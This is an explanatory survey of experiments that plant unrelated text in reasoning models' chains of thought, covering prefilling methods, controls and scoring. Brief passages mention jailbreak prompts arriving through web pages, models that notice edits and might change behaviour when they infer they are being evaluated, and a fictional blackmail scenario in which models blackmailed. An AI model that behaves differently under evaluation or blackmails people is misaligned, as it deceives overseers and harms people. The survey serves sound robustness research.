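# Testing whether reasoning models notice and discard unrelated text planted in their chain of thought

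## What it means to notice and discard planted text

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, called a *chain of thought*, before it gives an answer. Because the chain is ordinary text, a tester can stop the model partway, insert a passage unrelated to the problem, and let the model continue. Sometimes the model drops the passage and finishes the problem, and sometimes it starts writing about the passage's subject and never returns to the problem. Since 2025 several groups have run versions of this test, mostly on models whose weights anyone can download, and they have reached different conclusions about how well models handle the planted text. Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in the kind of text they planted and what they counted as success.

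### Reasoning models and their chains

Reasoning models are trained to reason step by step, though ordinary language models will also do it if a user asks. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) counts a model as a reasoning model if reinforcement learning directly taught it to write long chains of thought, or if it learned from the output of another model trained that way, which is called distillation. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Many of the models in these tests are small open models that the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled from its much larger R1.

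Special markers usually enclose the chain of thought, and the model writes its response to the user after the closing marker. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) treats the chain and the response as separate parts of the output. This matters because a model can lose track of the question in the chain and still return to it in the response.

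Reasoning models often recheck their work in their chains of thought, using phrases like "Wait" or "let me check". Researchers have credited this self-checking with much of the models' success, and some have compared it to human metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. Planting unrelated text in a chain is one way to test how much this self-checking catches.

### Why planted text shapes everything after it

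A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) describes this process as a loop. The model supplies p(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎), the probability of each possible next token given every token before it. The software picks one, adds it to the text so far, and gives the model the whole text as input for the next prediction.

Inside the chain, no label separates the tokens the model produced from tokens that somebody else typed in. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, write the situation after planting as

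(r, a) ~ M( · | q, [r_og, r_steer])

where M is the model, q the question, r_og the opening of the model's own chain and r_steer the planted text. The model draws the rest of its reasoning, r, and its answer, a, from a distribution that depends on all three. If it then writes a sentence on the planted topic, that sentence joins the input as well, and the off-topic part of the text grows. A sentence such as "that's a different topic" joins the input in just the same way.

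The question stays at the top of the input throughout, so a model that drifts off topic still has access to it. The question's influence on the next token, relative to that of the last few lines, is what varies.

Foreign text can affect a model's predictions even when the model writes nothing about it. Cetoli replaced the word "the" with a random noun every time a model produced it while answering a simple question, then measured surprisal in nats, −ln p(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎), which is high when a token was improbable. In all 19 models, average surprisal over the eight tokens after a swap was 0.06 to 0.54 nats higher than the average for an undisturbed answer. The model with the largest rise, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, remarked on the odd word in only 13% of its replies. A stray noun would presumably make the next tokens harder to predict in any text, whoever wrote it, so the rise is evidence that the models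 registered something odd, but not that they recognized the word as someone else's.

### A two-digit number and the US Constitution

In one example from von Recum and colleagues, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation had to find a two-digit number. Placing a 5 in front of the number gives a three-digit number that is 12 less than nine times the original. (The answer is 64, since 564 = 9 × 64 − 12.) The model began sensibly, restating the problem and writing the number as 10a + b.

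About 30% of the way through the chain, the researchers replaced the current step with a Wikipedia paragraph about how the Constitution had limited the federal government's power to end slavery before 1865. When the model continued, it wrote "Wait, hold on", noted that this was about slavery and the Civil War, and went on, "my problem is about a two-digit number. Let me refocus."

The researchers also tried a different sort of text on the same problem, a first-person sentence that starts reasoning about how bias gets into machine learning systems. This time the model followed the tangent for a while, giving an example about facial recognition before it wrote "I think I went a bit off track there." It had responded to the Wikipedia paragraph by remarking on the text, but here it came closer to admitting a mistake of its own, even though the researchers had started the detour.

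### Three abilities

Describing the slavery reply by saying that the model "caught" the planted text conflates at least three abilities.

A model discards planted text when it returns to the original question and answers it correctly. A tester can score this from the final answer alone.

A model shows that it has noticed off-topic text when it writes that the passage has nothing to do with the problem, as it plainly does in the slavery reply. A model might also notice the mismatch without mentioning it, and a tester who reads only what the model writes would miss that.

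A model might also notice that someone else put the text there. The slavery reply gives no evidence of this. "That's about slavery" describes only the subject of the text, and the model could have said the same thing if it had drifted onto the Civil War on its own.

Cetoli's word swaps show how much the last two can differ, although they altered the model's answer rather than its chain of thought. When one model was asked for the capital of Australia and "the" in its answer was replaced with "canoe", it wrote "Canoeberra" and then corrected itself to Canberra. Another, after a planted "rowboat", apologised and said it had meant to write something else. When models addressed the anomaly, they tended to attribute it to a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question, and fewer than one in a thousand replies stated that a word had been substituted.

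In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) told models that one step of their chain of thought had changed, and in what way, and asked them to find it. The models were far better at locating an inserted irrelevant step than a paraphrased or missing one. In a related experiment, the models had to tell whether their chain had changed at all, and accuracy fell well below chance when the inserted step was relevant to the problem but out of place. The models were also about as good at spotting changes in other models' chains as in their own. They may therefore be noticing mostly that a step doesn't belong, rather than that they didn't write it, and a test that plants only wildly unrelated text cannot distinguish between these.

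### Four outcomes

Noticing and discarding can each happen without the other. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this most clearly. Prefilling means supplying the beginning of a model's output so that it must continue from there. The paper sorts replies from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 by whether the model disowned the planted text and whether it went along with it. The same classification works for unrelated text.

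| Notices? | Discards? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model remarks that its problem is about a two-digit number, and solves it. |
| No | Yes | The chain never flags the planted passage, but the response works through the original question anyway. |
| Yes | No | Claude follows a planted opening to the planted conclusion, then, when asked, answers that the opening was not its own. |
| No | No | The chain carries on with the planted topic as if that had been the question. |

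Real runs don't always fit the grid. Yang and colleagues read 60 of them by hand, 30 successes and 30 failures, from a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation. They had started each chain with the first tenth of a chain that solved a different problem. In 16 of the successes, the model recognised in its chain that it was on the wrong question. In nine, it recovered only in the response. The other five were luck, such as a correct multiple-choice guess, and a tester who looked only at answers would have credited the model with discarding the passage. In 28 of the failures, the model continued along the lines of the planted text. In the other two, it returned to the question but made mistakes in solving it, so they count as failures to discard even though the model was no longer working on the planted text.

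Wang and colleagues' figures suggest that models often discard planted text without recognizing it as foreign, or recognize it and follow it anyway. They asked models for trivial preferences, such as indie or blockbuster games, kept only the questions on which a model's choice was stable, and planted text that argued for the other option. With planted reasoning, Claude moved away from the planted position while still claiming the text as its own in 25% of trials, and disowned the text but followed it in another 11%. Across all models and conditions, detecting the text and resisting it were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.08). The two seem to depend on different cues, since a mismatch in style mainly affected whether a model called the text foreign, while a mismatch in preference mainly affected whether it changed course.

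Those percentages may not carry over to the slavery passage, because the planted reasoning was on topic and argued about a matter of taste, with no right answer to return to. Outsiders also can't write into Claude's real chain of thought through its interface, so the researchers wrote into an imitation of one in the visible reply. The result still shows that testers have to measure noticing and discarding separately.

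### Why anyone runs the test

The practical worry is that a deployed model may search the web, run code or fetch documents while it reasons, which, as Li and Goyal point out, mixes tokens it did not produce into its chain of thought. Some of that material will be noisy or irrelevant, and some may be hostile. Yang and colleagues note that a web page could bring a jailbreak prompt, text designed to get a model to break its rules, into the reasoning. The analogy with planted text is loose, because a search result is normally labeled as one, while planted text appears to be the model's own words.

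Discarding planted text is not always the right response. Li and Goyal imagine a stronger model correcting a weaker one in the middle of a derivation, or a human overseer steering a chain of thought away from something unsafe. A model that discarded everything it hadn't written would lose this help too. They therefore paired their test of recovery from distracting text with a test of whether a model can build on good reasoning from a stronger model. The model should discard the slavery passage because it doesn't help find the number, regardless of who wrote it.

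Whether models notice planted text also matters to researchers, because they often edit chains of thought. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), for example, used up to five corrupted versions of each chain to see which steps influenced the answer. Others edit chains to shorten them or to remove unsafe steps. Napa and colleagues worry that a model which notices such an edit could work out that it is being evaluated and change its behaviour in response. Noticing planted text is therefore a problem in these experiments, though it is probably useful to an engineer who wants a model to ignore an irrelevant search result.

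The test also helps show what models check when they re-examine their reasoning. In 29 of the 30 failures that Yang and colleagues read, the model stopped to do this at least once, but it checked only the current step within the wrong problem, never whether it was on the right problem. Yet when shown an irrelevant passage and asked directly, models of the same family could mostly tell that it solved a different question. Planted text makes this failure easier to study because the tester knows exactly where the trouble starts. Yang and colleagues observe that the points where an undisturbed chain goes wrong are hard to find, or even to define.

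### Earlier work, 2023 to 2024

The models in these earlier studies are long out of date. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) added one irrelevant sentence to school maths problems, such as a remark about Claire's father in a question about the ages of Jessica and Claire. Of the problems that OpenAI's models of the time could solve in their original form, no prompting method got more than 18% right under every kind of irrelevant sentence. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) changed the chain of thought itself. One model wrote a mistaken version of a single step, and the original model continued from it. The study tested whether the answer depended on the reasoning, so following the error to a wrong answer counted as evidence that the model used its chain. A test of recovery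 would count the same behaviour as a failure. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (Zhou, Tao and colleagues, 2024) put irrelevant thoughts into the worked examples that precede a question, such as a list of the five oceans in the middle of a base-9 addition. GPT-3.5 lost between 1.4 and 19.8 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the task and the amount of noise, but its own reasoning on the test question was not altered. The tests since 2025 insert unrelated text, as Shi and colleagues did, into the model's own unfinished chain, as Lanham and colleagues did.

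## Choosing the problems and planting the text

The procedure starts with problems the model can already solve, because a model that fails after text is planted in its chain of thought might have failed anyway. Von Recum and colleagues give the most detailed account of how to plant unrelated text partway through a chain. They collected correct solutions, split each one into steps, replaced one step, deleted everything after it, and had the same model continue.

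### Problems every model can solve

For maths, the researchers started with 150,581 competition problems from NuminaMath, a public collection. They kept the 2,360 whose answers a program could read as a number, then dropped any that the full-size DeepSeek-R1 had not solved. Every model in the study attempted the remaining problems, and the maths set consists of 600 that they all answered correctly. The same rule gave 231 science problems and 326 logic problems. The logic problems came from tasks such as keeping track of seven shuffled objects.

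They also tried to make guessing less useful. The 20 most common answers accounted for 52.78% of the maths responses, so they kept at most 20 problems with any one answer. Guessing is still a concern in the logic set, because two of its five tasks (judging causes and spotting formal fallacies) have only two possible answers. A model that stopped working on the problem and picked one at random would be right half the time.

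Models choose their words partly at random, so one that solves a problem on one attempt may fail on the next. The selection therefore can't fully ensure, as intended, that "observed errors arise only from interventions". Li and Goyal sampled eight solutions to each problem and, for their strictest set, kept only problems that all 15 models solved every time. After a different-problem passage, Alibaba's small Qwen3-1.7B reached the right answer 91.3% of the time on problems it had always solved, but only 40.9% of the time on problems it had solved once in eight tries. Part of that gap comes from difficulty rather than distraction, since a model that returns to a hard question still has to solve it.

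If a strict filter keeps only problems that the weakest model can solve, the strongest model will find them all easy. Even after losing track of its reasoning, it can probably start again and finish quickly. Near-perfect scores for large models on such a set are therefore weaker evidence of how they would cope with a problem near the limit of their ability.

### Finding the insertion point

Reasoning models usually leave a blank line between steps, and von Recum and colleagues split each chain there, into steps R₁ to Rₙ. The position of a step is the number of characters up to and including it, divided by the number of characters in the whole chain:

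tᵢ = (|R₁| + |R₂| + … + |Rᵢ|) / (|R₁| + |R₂| + … + |Rₙ|)

Here |R| is the length of a step in characters. They chose the steps whose positions were closest to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

Suppose a chain has five steps of 120, 300, 280, 200 and 100 characters, or 1,000 in total. The steps end at 0.12, 0.42, 0.70, 0.90 and 1.0 of the way through the chain. If the target is 0.3, the second step ends closest to it, 0.12 away, compared with 0.18 for the first. The tester replaces the second step with the planted text and deletes the remaining three. The model then continues from the question, its own first step and the planted text.

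In this example the model keeps only 12% of its own chain, although the target insertion point is 0.3. A target of 0.5 would also select the second step, so the two conditions would be identical. Both problems shrink when a chain has many short steps, but anyone working with short chains should report the actual insertion positions.

An insertion point's position in the text also doesn't show how much of the problem the model has solved. By 0.9, a model may have written down the answer and started checking it, and can then recover by copying an earlier line. A tester can find these cases by cutting the untouched chain at the same point, closing the chain of thought immediately, and seeing whether the model answers correctly. Li and Goyal used this technique, which they call answer-forcing, to check whether reasoning borrowed from another model already contained the solution.

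Von Recum and colleagues made seven kinds of edit at five positions in the chain of thought and sampled eight continuations of each edited chain. This produced about 2.9 million continuations across nine models and three subjects. The most relevant edits here are the encyclopedia passage, the off-topic opening and the random characters. The other four paraphrase the chain or add a correct step, a wrong step or a false mathematical fact.

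In the main experiment, each model continued only its own chains. In a side experiment, QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, continued chains begun by a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation, and most of its continuations were correct on 97.1% of problems. By the same measure, the small model scored 65.3% on its own chains and 67.1% on QwQ's. The result depends mostly on which model continues the chain, so a tester who has models continue each other's chains has to record which model began each chain and which continued it.

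### Replacing a step or inserting beside it

Replacing a step with unrelated text also removes useful work. If the missing step set up the key equation, the model has to set it up again, and it may fail for that reason rather than because of the planted text. A tester can avoid this by leaving the step in place and inserting the text after it. Li and Goyal do this by keeping the model's own opening up to the end of a sentence and adding their passage on a new line. The drawback is that the model's last genuine step then sits right before the planted text, which may make it easier for the model to return to its original reasoning.

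Losing one step probably doesn't matter much in most cases. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) includes an experiment that deleted single steps from otherwise complete chains. In the vast majority of cases, this had no meaningful effect on whether the chain led to the right answer, apparently because chains are so repetitive. However, that experiment kept the later steps, which a planting test deletes.

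In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used a method closer to a planting test. They cut chains just before a chosen sentence and had the model continue from there, which they call resampling. The deleted idea often reappeared later in the new text, so they counted how many rounds of resampling it took before the idea stopped coming back. Most of their cases involved decisions in a fictional blackmail scenario, but a model can presumably also rewrite a deleted step of algebra.

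The opening of a chain may be an exception. Models tend to restate the question there, and Li and Goyal found that most models recovered better when the first paragraph stayed in place. Replacing the first step may therefore remove the model's main reminder of its task.

### What to plant

Unrelated text can differ from the chain around it in much more than subject. The published tests have used texts that vary in several ways at once:

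| Planted text | Voice | Length | Coherence | Closeness to the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic opening | First person, like the start of a chain | One sentence | Coherent, starts a line of thought | Unrelated; one of 100 topics |
| Encyclopedia passage | Impersonal | One paragraph | Coherent, complete in itself | Unrelated |
| Single fixed sentence | Impersonal | One sentence | Coherent, complete in itself | Unrelated; the same every time |
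| Different-problem passage | First person, real model reasoning | A tenth of a chain up to a whole one | Coherent, heading for another answer | Similar kind of task, wrong question |
| Random characters | None | A third of the garbled step | Incoherent | Mixed into a relevant step |

An off-topic opening tests whether a model will take up a new task because its own chain of thought seems to be starting one. Von Recum and colleagues used an ordinary language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, to write these openings. They gave it a topic from a list of 100 and asked for one sentence about it, beginning either with words like "Okay, so I need to" or with a statement of what the user supposedly wants. Many real chains begin this way, so the planted sentence looks like a fresh start. A sentence about what the user wants also misstates the task, and the model can discover this only by checking the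 question.

An encyclopedia passage tests whether a model can return to its problem after an interruption that sets no new task, though the abrupt change of style may itself warn the model. An off-topic opening is shorter and sounds like the model, so the two are hard to compare. If a model handles one better than the other, the reason could be voice, length or the implied task. A tester could separate voice from the other two by rewriting the same encyclopedia paragraph in the first person and planting both versions, but von Recum and colleagues have no such pair.

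Napa and colleagues plant the same sentence about the Amazon rainforest every time. Fixed wording removes one source of variation between problems, although the results might depend on that sentence. A short, finished statement of fact also gives the model little to follow, so it is better suited to testing whether a model notices planted text than whether the model can stop following it.

A passage about a different problem has the right style and is often sound reasoning, so a model can reject it only by comparing it with the question. Li and Goyal took their passages from the tested model's own work on other problems. Using passages from five other models instead changed the scores little for most models (for Qwen3-32B, from 71.8% to 73.8%), so it doesn't seem to matter much whether the passage is in the model's own style. They also put "Wait. Let me think" before each passage to smooth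 the transition, which gives the model an apparent reason to change direction.

Random characters can serve as a contrast to unrelated text. Von Recum and colleagues scattered them through a step until they made up a third of its length, which left the original letters in order and perhaps still readable. This tests whether a model can continue past visible damage, but it can't draw the model onto another subject. Yang and colleagues wrote 15 rambling passages by hand that sound like reasoning but contain no subject matter. These are a more useful contrast because an unrelated topic can't explain a model's failure after one of them.

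Unlike a model's own digressions, all of this text is off-policy, which is Macar and colleagues' term for an edit that the model would not plausibly have written at that point. In their blackmail scenario, they inserted sentences meant to discourage the model. Handwritten sentences and sentences from the same model's other chains barely changed how often it blackmailed someone. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had produced when resampled at that point had much larger effects. A model might therefore ignore a planted paragraph about slavery and still be misled by its own tangent.

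### Controls

The most basic control is to cut the chain, plant nothing, and let the model resume. Von Recum and colleagues instead compare each continuation with the model's original chain, which they had selected because it was correct.

Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus produced chains that were on average 441% longer than the originals after an off-topic opening, and 404% longer after a correct and relevant step. No other model's chains grew by more than 14% after a correct step. Something other than the unrelated text must account for most of the increase, perhaps the way the researchers stopped and restarted this model. Resuming from the untouched chain would have tested that explanation directly.

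The study's only control of this kind is the correct step, which Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct also wrote, and it changes how to interpret the accuracy figures. On maths problems with text planted at 0.1, the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation passed the test (at least five correct continuations out of eight) on 85.1% of problems after a correct step, 82.5% after an off-topic opening and 73.0% after an encyclopedia passage. The model had solved every problem before, so the pass rates for the off-topic opening and the encyclopedia passage are 17.5 and 27 percentage points below its original performance, but only about 3 and 12 points below its pass rate after a correct step.

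Even a correct step isn't a neutral baseline. It may help a small model by moving the solution forward, or disturb it by being in another model's style. Von Recum and colleagues also describe the correct step as an addition to the chain, while the encyclopedia passage replaces a step, so the two conditions may differ in how much of the model's own work remains.

Li and Goyal ran a similar control on problems that the models already solved every time. They planted the beginning of a correct solution from a stronger model, and every model still answered correctly at least 98% of the time. Another model's writing doesn't seem to cause errors by itself. However, some of the planted passages may have made the task easier by containing the answer. In harder problems, an average of 18.6% of such passages contained it.

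The remaining control is to delete the step and plant nothing, which would measure the effect of losing the step alone. The study by von Recum and colleagues also lacks this control, so a failure after an encyclopedia passage could in principle come from the lost step. The control would be easy to add because the procedure already deletes everything after the chosen step, so the chain would only need to resume one step earlier than in the untouched control. For their maths set, each of the two missing controls would take 24,000 more continuations per model, on top of the 168,000 they ran.

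Yang and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by planting the text at the start of the chain of thought. The model has no earlier reasoning to keep or delete, so an ordinary run without planted text serves as the control, and they report one for every model.

### Prefilling in practice

A language model receives a conversation as one string of text. A chat template, a small script supplied with the model, builds this string and adds markers showing where each turn begins and ends. To plant text, a tester writes out the user's question, the marker that opens the model's turn, the marker that opens the chain of thought, the reasoning steps to keep, and the planted text. The model then continues from the end of the planted text.

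The tester must leave out the marker that closes the chain of thought, because it would send the model straight to its response with no chance to correct itself while reasoning. The way the planted text ends also matters. Wang and colleagues cut their planted reasoning off in the middle of a sentence, which forces the model to continue it. Ending with a complete paragraph and a blank line makes it easier for the model to change direction, because it would normally start a new step there. A tester who mixes the two endings will make some planted texts harder to leave than others.

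Chat templates can spoil the test. Many are written for a finished last turn, so they may add an end-of-turn marker after the planted text, strip out the reasoning, or open the chain of thought a second time. The error is easy to miss because the model will usually still write something fluent. One quick check is to end the prefilled text halfway through a word. If the model doesn't complete the word, the text probably didn't arrive as intended.

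Napa and colleagues accessed their models through OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies that run open models. Some of those companies dropped system messages (the developer's standing instructions) that came after a prefilled turn, or merged them with other messages. The researchers therefore put their instructions in the user's message.

Wang and colleagues found that Inspect, a testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute, inserted formatting tags into messages from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 when it reloaded saved conversations. The tags were visible only in the raw requests, but Claude Opus 4.5 cited them when judging whether it had written the messages, and removing them substantially changed the results. In a test of whether a model notices planted text, an artifact like this can look like self-knowledge, so testers should save the raw requests and read some of them.

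### Which models allow it

Researchers can't run this test on most closed models. Yang and colleagues had to leave out OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet because users had no access to the chain of thought. In 2026, Napa and colleagues found that the interfaces to proprietary frontier models still did not support prefilling the chain of thought.

For a while, Anthropic let users write the beginning of Claude's visible reply, which is called prefilling. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response* specified that this did not work with extended thinking, its name for the reasoning mode. Wang and colleagues relied on prefilling for the imitation chain of thought they wrote for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude 4.6 and later models do not support it, according to a software vendor's changelog, Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). Anthropic notes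 in its developer reference that unsupported models return an error.

Editing a saved chain doesn't get around this either. Anthropic returns Claude's reasoning in encrypted blocks, which developers send back as the conversation continues. For some accounts and models, Anthropic now also rejects a request if the messages before such a block have changed.

That leaves models with downloadable weights. Anyone who runs one can give it any string without the developer's permission, so the method works on both new and old open models. Large models require a lot of hardware, though. Yang and colleagues needed four high-end 80-gigabyte graphics processors for a 70-billion-parameter model, and the largest open models are about ten times that size or more.

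Hosted services make it practical to test larger models if they pass the prefilled text through intact. In 2026, Napa and colleagues prefilled the chains of gpt-oss-120B, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking and Kimi K2.5, which has 1.1 trillion parameters. The nine models that von Recum and colleagues tested are much smaller, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and all date from the first half of 2025. Wang and colleagues found 22 models on OpenRouter that accepted some form of prefilling. Support can depend on the provider as well as the model, so testers should use the same provider throughout and check that it supports prefilling before a long run.

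## Scoring whether the text was discarded

After the same passage is planted in the same chain, a model may return to the problem in one continuation and follow the planted topic in another. Von Recum and colleagues counted how many of the eight continuations of each edited chain reached the right answer. The same behaviour can look close to perfect or rather poor depending on how that count is turned into a score.

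### Three pass marks

K denotes the count. A problem is *at-least-once robust* if K ≥ 1, *majority robust* if K ≥ 5, and *all-robust* if K = 8. A model's score is the share of problems that pass.

To see how far these can diverge, suppose every continuation independently has the same chance p of reaching the right answer. The chance of at least k successes in eight is then

P(K ≥ k) = Σ C(8, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)⁸⁻ʲ

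where the sum runs from j = k to j = 8, and C(8, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the eight succeed.

| Chance of success per continuation | At least once | Majority | Every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | ~100% | ~100% | 92% |
| 90% | ~100% | 99.5% | 43% |
| 70% | ~100% | 81% | 6% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 36% | 0.4% |
| 30% | 94% | 6% | <0.1% |

The majority test pushes scores towards the extremes. The majority score is higher than the success rate per continuation when that rate is above about 60%, and lower when it is below. Von Recum and colleagues focus on this test because an occasional unlucky sample affects it less, which is a fair reason if the question is whether planted text usually makes a model fail.

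The majority score is a poor guide to how often a user would see a failure. A model that fails one run in ten and one that fails one in a hundred both score above 99%. At the extreme, a model that gets exactly five out of eight runs right on every problem has a perfect majority score and a failure rate of 37.5%.

The success rate p varies between problems, and comparing the three scores gives some idea of how the failures are spread. If a model succeeds in 90% of its runs on every problem, it scores about 100%, 99.5% and 43%. If it always solves nine problems in ten and never solves the tenth, its average success rate is also 90%, but all three scores are 90%. The first model is slightly unreliable on every problem, while the second always fails on particular problems because of the planted text. These two patterns are hard to tell apart if a tester publishes only the majority score.

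It isn't always clear which measure a table reports. The appendix by von Recum and colleagues lists "robustness metrics" for 600 maths problems. One entry is 0.851, which can't be a share of 600 problems, because 510 problems would give 0.850 and 511 would give 0.852. The entries look more like averages over the 4,800 single continuations in each condition. The earlier maths figures for the small DeepSeek distillation after a correct step, an off-topic opening and an encyclopedia passage come from this table, so they are probably shares of continuations, not pass rates on the majority test.

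### Average accuracy, with and without planting

The simplest alternative is to drop the pass mark and report the average share of continuations that succeed, as Li and Goyal do in their recoverability score. This average estimates the chance that a single run will recover, which is what most users would want to know.

Yang and colleagues also use averages, but they compare accuracy on a whole set of questions with and without planted text, including the questions a model gets wrong anyway. The accuracy after planting is then a mixture:

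accuracy after planting = b · r + (1 − b) · g

Here b is the share of questions the model solves without the planted text. Only r measures recovery, because it is the share of those questions that the model still solves with the text planted. The variable g is the share of the other questions that the model happens to get right with the text planted.

Suppose two models both have r = 75% and g = 0, but one solves 90% of the questions without the planted text and the other solves 50%. Planting the text lowers the first model's accuracy from 90% to 67.5%, a loss of 22.5 points, and the second's from 50% to 37.5%, a loss of 12.5 points. The second model seems less affected only because it solved fewer questions to begin with. A tester can avoid this misleading comparison by removing the questions that the model can't solve without the planted text, or by reporting them separately so that readers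 can work out r.

Filtering can also make planted text appear to cause failures that are due to chance. A problem that a model solves 70% of the time will often pass a filter that requires one correct solution. It will then fail the majority test 19% of the time and the every-time test 94% of the time, even if the planted text has no effect. Comparing unfiltered averages avoids this problem because chance affects both averages equally. It is probably best to filter first, then run the untouched-chain control on the remaining problems.

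A large sample can make a result look more precise than it is, because eight continuations of one chain share a question and an opening and so are not independent. For a success rate of 95%, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points if all 4,800 continuations count as independent, and about 0.9 points if only the 600 problems do. The true standard error is between these values, and a tester can estimate it by resampling whole problems.

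### Lucky guesses

A model that has gone off topic may still produce an answer, and on a multiple-choice question that answer may be right by chance. Suppose a model has 80% accuracy undisturbed, and planted text derails 60% of its runs. The other 40% succeed at the usual rate, which contributes 0.4 × 80% = 32%. If the derailed runs guess evenly among four options, they add 0.6 × 25% = 15%, for a total score of 47%. On open-ended questions, where a guess almost never works, the model would score about 32%. Dividing these scores by the 80% baseline gives recovery rates of 59% and 40%, although the planted text derailed the same share of runs in both cases.

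One can run this backwards. If s is the score after planting, b the undisturbed accuracy and m the number of options, the share of derailed runs is

d = (b − s) / (b − 1/m)

which gives (0.80 − 0.47) / (0.80 − 0.25) = 0.6. This is only a rough correction, because it assumes that every derailed run names an option and that the guesses are even. Some derailed runs will give no usable answer.

An at-least-once score on multiple-choice questions is almost worthless as evidence of recovery, because pure guessing usually passes. With four options, guessing passes the at-least-once test on 90% of problems and the majority test on under 3%. With two options, as in part of von Recum and colleagues' logic set, guessing passes the majority test 36% of the time.

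Two of the five question sets used by Yang and colleagues are multiple choice, and these contain 1,370 of the 2,064 questions. A model can guess the right option, which fits with the lucky successes they found when they read transcripts. Correcting for guessing matters most when comparing question sets, since a model might appear to recover better on science than on maths simply because the science questions have options.

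### What recovery costs

A model can return to the question and solve it, yet take far longer than it would have done otherwise. Von Recum and colleagues measure this as the percentage change in the length of the chain, leaving out the planted text:

change = 100 × (new length − planted length − original length) / original length

Suppose the original chain has 2,000 tokens. The tester keeps the first 600 and plants 100, and the model then writes another 2,000. Without the planted text, the new chain has 2,600 tokens, so the change in length is +30%.

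The same percentage change can result from quite different reactions. If the tester had kept 1,800 tokens and the model had written another 800, the change would also be +30%, but the continuation would be four times as long as the part of the original chain it replaced, compared with 1.4 times in the first case. It therefore helps to compare the continuation with the part it replaces, particularly for late insertion points.

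Averages of percentage changes are also lopsided, because a chain can shrink by at most 100% but can grow by any amount. If nine chains stay the same length and the tenth becomes eleven times as long, the mean change is +100% and the median is zero. Both are useful, the mean for tracking total compute and the median for describing what usually happens.

Filtering the original chains can also add some apparent growth. Von Recum and colleagues discarded chains that never reached an end marker, as well as the longest 2%. If the continuations aren't filtered the same way, they will be longer on average even when the planted text has no effect. This is another reason to resume some chains with nothing planted.

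Token limits distort the measurement in the other direction, making the increase in length look smaller. Li and Goyal allowed 32,000 tokens, while Yang and colleagues allowed 32,668 for the DeepSeek distillations and 16,384 for two other model families. If an undisturbed chain takes 20,000 tokens and the disturbed one would have taken 50,000, a limit of 32,000 reduces the measured increase from 150% to 60%. Leaving unfinished chains out of the average makes this worse, since it removes the longest chains.

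Accuracy is also less informative when chains are cut off at the length limit, because a model that never left the planted topic and one that was halfway through the right calculation both end up without an answer. A tester should report how many runs hit the limit, read some of them, and ideally rerun them with a higher limit. Von Recum and colleagues' table of generation settings doesn't list a limit, which makes their longest chains harder to interpret.

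### Reasoning after the end marker

Some software closes the chain of thought when a reasoning budget runs out, then lets the model write its response. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, found that the model often continues reasoning after this point.

One study tested four open reasoning models with two early-exit methods, which save computing time by inserting the marker that ends the chain of thought once a model's trial answers look confident or stop changing. Sometimes the model carried on reasoning in the response, with "Wait" and further checks, and later wrote a second end marker. QwQ-32B did this on 34% of questions with one method and 23% with the other, averaged over five question sets. The 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation did so on 16% and 28%, and the other two models stayed below 3%. This never happened when a model had ended its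 own chain, but it did happen when the reasoning budget ran out, in 22% of such cases for the DeepSeek model on one set of maths problems with the first method.

Responses with a second end marker were typically about 2 to 22 times as long as responses without one. A length count that stops at the first end marker leaves out this extra text. It also misses cases where a model stays on the planted topic throughout the chain and works out the original question in its response.

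Koh and colleagues suspected that the models were giving the inserted marker too little attention (the weight a model puts on each earlier token when it predicts the next one). When they increased that weight for the 14-billion-parameter model, the rate under the first method fell from 16.3% to 3.8%. However, accuracy also fell, from 91.9% to 79.8%, on the 99 maths problems where the model had previously kept reasoning, apparently because the additional reasoning had helped it reach correct answers.

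This affects answer-forcing because the model might reach a correct answer by reasoning after the marker, leading the tester to conclude wrongly that the chain already contained the solution. One remedy is to insert the beginning of the final answer immediately after the marker. When Koh and colleagues did this, the average response shrank from 1,252 tokens to 136. Forbidding a second marker increased the average to 2,189 tokens.

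An ordinary planting test lets the model end its own chain of thought, so this problem should arise only in runs that reach a reasoning budget. Those are likely to be the runs that the planted text disturbed most.

### When the chain already states an answer

Testers often corrupt a chain of thought at several points and compare where the corruption harms performance most. Garcia (2026) found in *The Last Word Often Wins* that this comparison may mainly identify the sentence that states the answer.

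Garcia showed models a question with a finished solution and asked for the final answer. The solutions came from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and ended with a line such as "The answer is 24". Garcia then corrupted every step in the first, middle or last third of the solution, for instance by changing numbers and swapping plus for minus. On 100 problems, Alibaba's small Qwen 2.5-3B got 97% right with the intact solution. Corrupting the first or middle third made no real difference, but corrupting the last third reduced accuracy to 21%.

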